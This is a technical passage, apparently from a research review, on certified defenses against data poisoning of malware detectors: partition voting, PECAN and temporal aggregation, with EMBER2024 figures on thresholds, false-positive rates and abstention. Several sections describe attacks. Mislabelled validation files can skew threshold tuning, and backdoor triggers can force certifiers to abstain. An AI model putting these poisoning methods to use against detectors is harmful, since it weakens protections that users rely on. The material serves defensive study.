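If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. Wang and colleagues also trained the base models on automatically altered copies of the images to make their learners more data-efficient. At similar accuracy, partition voting could then certify predictions against roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. Executables have no direct equivalent of rotating or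 recoloring a picture, so a malware company would need another way to learn more from each file.

### What average accuracy can hide

Rare families have little effect on certified accuracy averaged over a whole test set. The EMBER2024 test set includes 2,709 files from 75 families that are absent from the training set. These files make up 0.45% of the 606,000 test files, so a detector could miss every one of them and lose less than half a percentage point.

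Some evidence suggests that such files are harder to detect, but it comes from an ordinary detector without certificates. In EMBER2024, a LightGBM detector's area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 when the new families were the only malware. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the measure tends to fall when malware makes up a smaller share of the test set.

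Zhang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 79.06% for partition voting on EMBER with 600 altered files, but this is an average over the whole test set. The system might certify most files in every family, or nearly all files in the large families and none in the small ones. Grouping the results by family size would show which is true. EMBER2024 makes this possible because it has family labels for 1,356,182 of its 1,616,000 malicious training and test files.

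### Poison that stays in the archive

When a detector is retrained, its certificate has to cover all the poisoned files still in the training set, including those inserted before earlier rounds of training. EMBER2024's training set contains 50,500 files from each of 52 weeks. If a company divided it into 3,000 partitions, even a unanimous vote could withstand no more than 1,500 inserted files, or about 29 a week. If the company kept a second year of files without adding partitions, the limit would fall to about 14 a week.

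Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting when an attacker acts instead of how many samples the attacker plants. They give each sample a *birth date*, the time when it became available for collection. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the earliest and latest birth dates among the samples the attacker inserted or removed, and *t*ₑ is the end of data collection, then

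- *earliness* = *t*ₑ − *t*₁ + 1
- *duration* = *t*₂ − *t*₁ + 1.

For example, if an attacker plants files in September and October and collection ends in December, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. A prediction is *temporally robust* up to a given earliness or duration if it stays correct under every attack within that limit, however many samples the attacker changes.

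Wang and Feizi's defense, *temporal aggregation*, trains one new model in each period on data from the latest *n* periods, and the most recent *k* models vote. An attack with an earliness of *τ*, meaning that it began *τ* periods ago, can affect only the last *τ* models. The verdict is certified if the older models would outvote those *τ* models even if all *τ* voted for the attacker's class. If 24 monthly models all classify a file as malicious, the verdict is certified for an earliness of up to 11 months.

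When the vote is split, the period the certificate covers depends on which models are in the minority. Suppose 18 of the 24 models classify a file as malicious. The certificate still covers 11 months if the six newest models classify it as benign, but only five months if the six oldest do. The oldest models are likely to classify new malware as benign because they finished training before it existed.

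An attack of limited duration can happen at any time and affects up to *τ* + *n* − 1 models. If each model trains on 12 months of data, one month of poison can affect 12 of the 24 models, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous malicious verdict. Training each model on a longer period therefore weakens the duration certificate but does not affect the earliness certificate.

### Results on news headlines

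Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. They tested on each of the last 35 months, training only on headlines from earlier months. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could certify a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Ordinary accuracy was only slightly below the 54.09% of a single model trained on the latest month.

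They also measured how accurate a single model was with more history, without certificates:

| Category | Trained on the latest month | Trained on the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on world news fell by more than half and accuracy on college headlines rose by 15 points. Accuracy could differ across malware families in the same way, since some families change quickly and others have few samples in any one month.

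Temporal aggregation would have practical advantages for malware detection. If a company trained one model on each week of EMBER2024, each model would train on 50,500 files instead of the 200 in a small partition, and each scan would run 52 models instead of 3,000. By calculation, a unanimous malicious verdict would withstand any attack that began in the last 25 weeks. Older datasets cover less time. According to *EMBERSim* (2023), 95% of the files in EMBER's 2018 edition first appeared that year, enough for only about a dozen monthly models.

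### Dates that an attacker cannot change

The proof assumes that attackers can't give a sample a birth date from outside the period in which they were active. Compile times don't meet this condition because whoever makes the file can change them. The date of first submission to VirusTotal is a better choice because the platform records it, and EMBER2024 includes it for every file. The company would still have to trust the platform's records.

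Labels cause a further problem because they can change after the file arrives. EMBER2024 bases its labels on the most recent antivirus verdicts from a repeat check, made at least 90 days after each file was first submitted. If a file arrives in March and an attacker gets antivirus engines to change their verdicts on it in June, the poisoned sample is still dated March.

To avoid this, a company could date each sample from when its label became final and freeze the training data for each completed period. With EMBER2024's waiting time, even the newest model's training data would include no malware from the last 90 days. Mistakes found later would also have to stay in the older models, unless the corrections came from a source the attacker couldn't influence.

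Deduplication is easier to handle because EMBER2024 compares files only with others from the same week. If each model trains on one week of data, a planted file can cause files to be removed from only one model's training set.

Temporal aggregation works best against short campaigns, such as the burst of ransomware variants on VirusTotal. It can't certify a verdict against an attacker who has been planting files for more than half the period the models cover, even at one file a week. A certificate based on the number of planted files could still cover that attack.

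## Detection at low false-positive rates

An antivirus product scans far more harmless files than malicious ones, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. On the 303,000 benign files in the *EMBER2024* test set, a detector flags 3,030 files at a false-positive rate of 1%, 303 at 0.1%, and about 30 at 0.01%. A company that scans a million benign files a day would get 10,000, 1,000, or 100 false alarms at the same rates, and each one may block a program that somebody needs.

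*EMBER2024* states that many detection tasks require a false-positive rate below 0.1%. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the requirement at 0.01% or lower. Detection rates at such low false-positive rates are well below the accuracies papers usually report. Nguyen and colleagues used ensembles and estimates of each model's uncertainty to raise detection at a 0.001% false-positive rate from 69% to 80% on a large industry dataset.

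At the easier false-positive rate of 1%, the LightGBM model released with *EMBER2024* catches 94.48% of malware, and *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) still quotes this figure. A newer detector in *Bytes to Threats* (2026), which reads raw bytes, catches 98.58% on its own test set but flags 1.94% of benign files. That test set has only 13,022 benign files, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would amount to about one file, too few to measure.

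Suppose one scanned file in 1,000 is malicious. Among a million files, a detector with the EMBER2024 model's rates would catch 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. An operator who wants a lower false-positive rate has to raise the cutoff for flagging a file. In a voting ensemble, this means requiring more than a simple majority of votes to flag it.

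### Certificates for any vote threshold

Let *m* be the number of models, out of *k*, that call a file malicious. The ensemble flags the file if *m* is at least the vote threshold *t*. As in the majority-vote proof, *r* inserted or deleted training files can change at most *r* votes. This gives two rules:

- A flagged file stays flagged if *m* − *r* ≥ *t*, so its certified radius is *m* − *t*.
- An unflagged file stays unflagged if *m* + *r* < *t*, so its certified radius is *t* − 1 − *m*.

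With 3,000 models, a majority vote that treats ties as benign has a threshold of *t* = 1,501, and the rules give the same radii as the majority formula. The largest possible radius is *k* − *t* for a malicious verdict and *t* − 1 for a benign one. These add up to *k* − 1, so raising the threshold reduces the protection of malicious verdicts and increases that of benign ones by the same amount.

The next table shows this for 3,000 models and 600 inserted files.

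| Threshold *t* | Malicious votes needed to certify a flagged file | Most malicious votes a certified unflagged file can have | Largest radius, malicious verdict | Largest radius, benign verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501 | 2,101 | 900 | 1,499 | 1,500 |
| 1,800 | 2,400 | 1,199 | 1,200 | 1,799 |
| 2,100 | 2,700 | 1,499 | 900 | 2,099 |
| 2,400 | 3,000 | 1,799 | 600 | 2,399 |
| 2,700 | cannot certify | 2,099 | 300 | 2,699 |

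If poisoning can change 600 votes, the ensemble can certify only malware that all 3,000 models detect at a threshold of 2,400, and none at higher thresholds. If an attacker alters 600 files, which can change 1,200 votes, the highest usable threshold is 1,800.

High thresholds suit a company mainly worried about attackers getting innocent software flagged, but are bad for one worried about hidden malware, which is the more common concern. If the threshold is a share *θ* of the models and each partition holds *s* files on average, a malicious verdict can withstand an insertion rate of at most (1 − *θ*)/*s*. At *s* = 200, that is 0.25% for a majority vote, 0.1% for an 80% threshold and 0.05% for a 90% threshold.

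### Reading a certified detection rate from the votes

The ensemble's ordinary detection rate, *D*(*t*), is the share of malware with at least *t* malicious votes. Its ordinary false-positive rate, *F*(*t*), is the share of benign files with at least *t*. The first rule implies that the share of malware that stays flagged despite *r* poisoned files is at least *D*(*t* + *r*). The second implies that the false-positive rate under attack is at most *F*(*t* − *r*).

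A certified detection rate is the ordinary detection rate at a stricter threshold. Anyone with the vote counts can calculate it for every poisoning budget without training another model.

An operator may also want the false-positive rate to stay below its limit during an attack. If a threshold of *u* meets the limit on clean data, the operator must raise the threshold to *t* = *u* + *r*, and the certified detection rate becomes *D*(*u* + 2*r*). With 3,000 models, *r* = 600 and *u* = 1,800, detection of a malware sample is certified only if every model votes to flag it on clean data.

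In PECAN's version of the first rule, *m* counts only the networks that provably keep voting "malicious" when the attacker edits the file. In the second rule, it counts every network that doesn't provably keep voting "benign". For an ideal bagging ensemble with *n* training files, a flagged file stays flagged after *r* files are inserted into the training set if its malicious vote share is at least *θ*(1 + *r*/*n*)ˢ. With EMBER's 600,000 files, *s* = 200 and *r* = 600, the factor (1 + *r*/*n*)ˢ is 1.221. A unanimous vote then meets this condition for thresholds up to 81.9%, slightly above the 80% limit for 3,000 partitions, but allowing for sampling error would lower that figure.

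### Few models, few thresholds

An ensemble of *k* models has only *k* useful vote thresholds, which limits the choice of false-positive rates when *k* is small. Suppose five models each flag 5% of benign files and make their mistakes independently. The ensemble's false-positive rate is then 2.26% if flagging a file takes two votes, 0.12% if it takes three, and 0.003% if it takes four. An operator who can tolerate 1% has to require three votes and lose some detection. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the rates would differ, but there would still be only five thresholds.

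Each extra vote required for a malicious verdict reduces the verdict's radius by one, which is also a larger share of the radius in a small ensemble. With five models, requiring four votes leaves a radius of at most 1, and requiring all five leaves a radius of 0.

Averaging the models' scores allows finer adjustment. Suppose each model gives the file a score between 0 and 1, and the ensemble flags it if the average is at least *c*. One inserted file can change one model's score by at most 1, and so the average by at most 1/*k*. If the average is *S*, a flagged file is safe against *r* inserted files when

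*S* − *r*/*k* ≥ *c*.

A tighter calculation uses the individual scores. The worst attack on a flagged file sets the *r* highest scores to 0, so the ensemble checks whether the remaining scores still total at least *kc*. The worst attack on an unflagged file sets the *r* lowest scores to 1, so the ensemble checks whether the new total is still below *kc*.

If 3,000 models all give a file a score of 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.6, the simple formula gives a radius of 900 and the tighter calculation gives 1,000. Voting with a 60% threshold gives 1,200, because a score of 0.9 counts as a full vote. Averaging isn't always worse, though, because it also includes elevated scores that are too low to count as malware votes.

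The proof requires bounded scores. Boosted trees produce unbounded raw scores, and if the ensemble averaged those, a single poisoned model could shift the average by any amount. Converting each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging prevents this.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to keep *t* near half the models and make each model stricter, for example by having it vote "malicious" only when its score exceeds 0.9. The radius is still *m* − *t*, provided each model's cutoff is a constant or depends only on that model's own partition. Malware would also receive fewer "malicious" votes, so an experiment would be needed to determine whether this works better than raising *t*.

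### Thresholds tuned on files from outsiders

In all these proofs, *t* is a constant, but operators usually tune it. A company might hold out 100,000 benign files for validation and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 0.1% of them (100 files). If those files come from the same public sources as the training data, an attacker can influence the threshold as well as the models.

Suppose 101 of the validation files are malware labelled benign, and all 3,000 models classify them as malicious. Any threshold that a file can reach then flags at least 101 files labelled benign, which is over the limit, so the tuning procedure chooses a threshold that no file can reach and the detector stops flagging anything. If the company sets aside a tenth of its incoming files for validation, about 1,010 planted files would put 101 in the validation set.

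The company would surely notice a detector that never raises an alarm. Fifty such files would be harder to spot, but they would use up half the false-positive allowance, so the threshold would rise until the detector flagged only 0.05% of the genuine benign files. The company would miss more malware while the measured false-positive rate stayed on target.

The obvious solution is to tune the detector on benign files that the company's own staff have vetted. Even if testing produces no false alarms, about 3,000 benign files are needed to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

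Vetted validation files aren't quite enough, however. The tuned threshold also depends on how the ensemble votes on those files, and poison in the training set can change those votes. If *r* poisoned files change each validation file's vote count by at most *r*, they can move the tuned threshold by at most *r*. A flagged file is then certain to stay flagged only if

*m* − *r* ≥ *t* + *r*,

which halves the radius. A file with 2,700 malicious votes and a threshold of 1,800 has a radius of 900 if the threshold is fixed and 450 if the company tunes it after training.

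To keep the full radius, the company could set the threshold before training, perhaps using an ensemble trained only on trusted files, and accept whatever false-positive rate results. It could measure that rate on vetted files and investigate if it changes. Tuning a threshold separately for each partition also preserves the proof, but a partition of 200 files has only about 100 benign ones, far too few to find a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

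### What certification costs on clean files

The fourth version of the PECAN paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the following results for EMBER test files without a trigger. The training set contained 600 poisoned files. In the last two rows, "correct" and "wrong" count only verdicts certified against 600 altered files. PECAN's certificate also covers three changed features in the tested file.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
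|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 98.37% | 1.63% | never |
| PECAN's 3,000 networks, always answering | 89.15% | 10.85% | never |
| Partition voting, 3,000 networks | 79.06% | 15.74% | 5.20% |
| PECAN, 3,000 networks | 42.44% | 1.14% | 56.42% |

Splitting the data accounts for much of the loss. PECAN's ensemble is 9.2 percentage points less accurate than a single network even when it never abstains and gives no certificates. If partition voting could not abstain, its accuracy would be at most 84.26%, which assumes it would correctly classify every file on which it now abstains. PECAN's networks may do better because Zhang and colleagues train them to give stable answers, which could also keep them from overfitting to 200 files.

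The third version of the paper reports results separately for malware and benign files. Half of EMBER's test files are malicious, so averaging the two results for partition voting gives 71.8% correct and 23.3% abstentions. These figures differ from those in the table above, so either the ensembles or the way of counting changed between versions, and the results are not directly comparable. The next table again counts the certified systems' verdicts, right or wrong, only when they have a certificate, so the share of benign files wrongly flagged by these systems is not a full false-positive rate.

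| System | Malware correctly flagged | Malware called benign | Malware, abstains | Benign files wrongly flagged | Benign files, abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 98.54% | 1.46% | never | 1.83% | never |
| Isolation forest filter | 99.11% | 0.89% | never | 10.68% | never |
| Partition voting, 3,000 models | 64.58% | 1.97% | 33.45% | 7.91% | 13.14% |
| PECAN, 3,000 models | 34.38% | 0.71% | 64.91% | 5.17% | 40.96% |
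| Feature partitioning, 8 models | 61.64% | 0.40% | 37.96% | 0.02% | 8.80% |

Filtering also causes false alarms. The isolation forest raised the false-positive rate from 1.83% to 10.68%.

Under partition voting, a malicious verdict needs at least 2,701 of the 3,000 votes for this certificate, and 7.91% of benign files got that many. The false-positive rate would therefore still be almost 8% if the operator required 90% of the models to agree that a file is malicious.

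To reach a 1% false-positive rate, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 2,701, where no malicious verdict can have a radius of more than 298. At that rate, this ensemble therefore can't certify the detection of any malware against 600 inserted files. The headline figure of 79.06% certified accuracy doesn't show this limitation. Better base classifiers or larger partitions could overcome it.

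Feature partitioning does much better on benign files, probably because each of its models trains on all the files. But its certificate covers only changed features, and a malicious verdict needs all eight votes to withstand the loss of three. The table therefore shows that 61.64% of malware and only 0.02% of benign files got a unanimous malicious vote. Requiring unanimity would give a very low false-positive rate, but the certified radius would be zero. With a threshold of five votes, 61.64% of malware is certified to be detected, but the false-positive rate could be anywhere between 0.02% and 8.82%.

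### What to do when the system abstains

An operator still has to decide how to handle a file that gets no certified verdict. A voting ensemble gives no certified verdict when the number of malicious votes is between *t* − *r* and *t* + *r* − 1. Blocking all those files has the same effect as lowering the threshold to *t* − *r*, and letting them all run has the same effect as raising it to *t* + *r*.

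Each policy comes with its own guarantee, as long as the attacker stays within the budget. If the operator blocks uncertain files, the system will stop everything that an ensemble trained on clean data would have flagged at the original threshold. If the operator lets them run, it will never stop a file that the clean ensemble would have passed. No single policy gives both guarantees, and the price of either is high:

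| System | Malware stopped if uncertain files run | Benign files stopped | Malware stopped if uncertain files are blocked | Benign files stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 64.58% | 7.91% | 98.03% | 21.05% |
| PECAN | 34.38% | 5.17% | 99.29% | 46.13% |
| Feature partitioning | 61.64% | 0.02% | 99.60% | 8.82% |

These figures come from the third version's results for files without a trigger. Only feature partitioning has a false-positive rate below 1% under either policy, and it then misses more than a third of the malware.

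The third option is deeper analysis, such as running the file in an isolated environment or asking a human analyst. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give simple formulas for such systems. If the system abstains on a share *a* of the files, then

- average usefulness = (1 − *a*) × usefulness of the model + *a* × usefulness of the fallback
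- average cost = cost of the model + *a* × cost of the fallback.

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify something. If cost rises in proportion to time, then with analysts as the fallback, partition voting would cost about 132 times as much per benign file as the model alone, and PECAN about 411 times as much. Out of a million benign files a day, partition voting would send 131,400 to the analysts and PECAN would send 409,600.

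A fallback can correct an error only if the prediction has no certificate, because certified predictions never reach an analyst. Based on the fourth version's results, adding a perfect fallback to partition voting would raise accuracy only from 79.06% to 84.26%, because most of partition voting's errors have certificates. PECAN with a perfect fallback would reach 98.86%, slightly better than the undefended network, but the fallback would have to classify more than half of the samples.

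The fallback also has to resist poisoning. If the operator sends uncertain files to an ordinary detector trained on the same data, accuracy on clean files will look excellent, but an attacker can still use the poisoned data to control the verdicts on files that the certificate doesn't cover.

Other uses of uncertain models have run into similar drawbacks. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* cites a test on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an AI system reads. To miss at most 1% of the attacks, the tested system had to send 92.55% of its inputs for further review.

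### Attacks that provoke abstention

An attacker who can't change a verdict may still be able to make the system abstain, which often takes fewer poisoned files. Suppose 2,200 of 3,000 models flag a malicious file, the threshold is 1,501, and the operator requires a radius of 600. The file's radius is 699. Changing the verdict could take as few as 700 poisoned files, but 100 could be enough to reduce the radius to 599 and make the system abstain. If the operator allows files to run when the system abstains, those 100 could be enough to let the malware run.

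Each inserted file lowers the radius by at most one, so a file with a radius of at least 2*r* keeps a radius of at least *r* after *r* insertions. Guaranteeing an answer therefore requires twice the radius needed to guarantee the verdict. With *r* = 600 and a majority vote, the file needs 2,701 malicious votes for that guarantee. The same holds for PECAN, because turning one stable vote into an abstention also lowers the radius by one.

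Lorenz and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on single image-recognition networks. Their certifier is similar to PECAN's stability check and proves that small changes to an image won't change its classification. They added triggered images with random labels to the training set, so that the network would not classify images with the trigger consistently. For handwritten digits, they poisoned 1% of the training set, or about 600 images.

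The trigger made many proofs fail. In one setting, the certifier could prove 92.3% of the verdicts on triggered images without the attack, but only 15.7% with it. On clean images the figure fell by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor. In a version where the attacker controls the training, the largest drop on digit images was 85 percentage points, and across all experiments it was as much as 95.

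Training the network to withstand larger changes did not solve the problem. At the largest setting tested, the certified share on triggered digits fell only from 94.8% to 93.6%. But accuracy on triggered images averaged 8.8% across the settings, so most of those certificates must have been for wrong answers. Adapting existing backdoor defenses had little or no effect.

Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertain apps to human reviewers. An attacker could put the trigger into a widely used library, which would send large numbers of legitimate apps to review and stop updates. They did not test this on malware. A partitioned ensemble would limit how many models each poisoned file can affect, but an attacker who poisoned 1% of EMBER would have 6,000 files, about two for each of 3,000 partitions.

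An attacker can flood the queue for deeper analysis without poisoning any training data, by submitting many files that the models already disagree about. Operators could limit how many files each source can send to the queue, but that wouldn't help against a trigger spread through other people's software.

### Training and scanning costs

Training takes fairly little compute. Zhang and colleagues trained PECAN's networks for EMBER on one graphics processor in 1.3 hours for 200 models and 0.6 hours for 400. The larger ensemble took less time because each network made 50 passes through its data instead of 100. With disjoint partitions, one pass by every model covers the training set once, however many models there are. The 3,000-model ensemble used 300 passes, which would take roughly four hours at the same pace, plus the overhead of starting 3,000 training runs.

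Scanning takes longer because every model has to process every file. In the image tests from *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 3 narrowed models took about twice as long to classify images as one full-sized network, and 9 took four times as long. Training time stopped falling at about 9 models.

For a million files a day, 3,000 models have to produce three billion scores, or about 35,000 a second. The company needs to extract each file's features only once, which limits the increase in total computation. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) point out in *EXE-Bench* that customers' laptops are unlikely to have the hardware for hundreds of predictions at once, so a large ensemble would probably have to run on the company's servers.

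The ensemble can save time by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the verdict. With 3,000 models and a threshold of 2,400, it can stop after 601 benign votes, because the file can no longer be flagged. Certifying that verdict against 600 inserted files requires 1,201 benign votes, compared with 2,100 under a majority vote. Since most scanned files are benign, a high threshold could make scanning considerably faster, but it weakens the protection against hidden malware.

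### Measuring certified detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy on EMBER but not the share of malware whose detection they can certify at a chosen false-positive rate. Ponte and colleagues leave the same gap in their benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors. They set the ordinary detectors to a false-positive rate of 1% but leave the certifiable ones on a majority vote because changing the output "might interfere with their certification schema".

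Those detectors are certified against edits to the tested file, not against poisoning. Some split a program into chunks, classify each chunk and count the votes. If an edit can affect only a limited number of chunks, the threshold rules above should also apply, with chunks in place of models. Moving the threshold would change the radii but wouldn't invalidate the method.

A useful poisoning experiment could use *EMBER2024*, whose 52 training weeks contain 2,626,000 files. Researchers would hash those files into 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 partitions and train a LightGBM model on each partition. Each model would train on about 8,750 files with 300 partitions and about 875 with 3,000. Researchers would set the vote thresholds using trusted benign files and a separate ensemble trained on trusted data, and record how many models flag each file from the dataset's last 12 weeks.

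The main result would be the share of malware that stays flagged with 0, 10, 100 and 600 inserted files, at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. For each threshold and number of insertions, the researchers should also give the highest false-positive rate the insertions could cause. At 0.01%, the test set would yield only about 30 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.007% to 0.014%. Measuring lower rates would take more benign files.

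The experiment should include the dataset's 6,315 "challenge" files, malware that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. An ordinary LightGBM detector's area under the precision–recall curve is 0.572 when tested on these files, compared with 0.997 on the regular test set, though part of the difference comes from the smaller share of malware. If the researchers published the vote counts for every file, an operator could calculate the certified detection rate for any threshold and budget.
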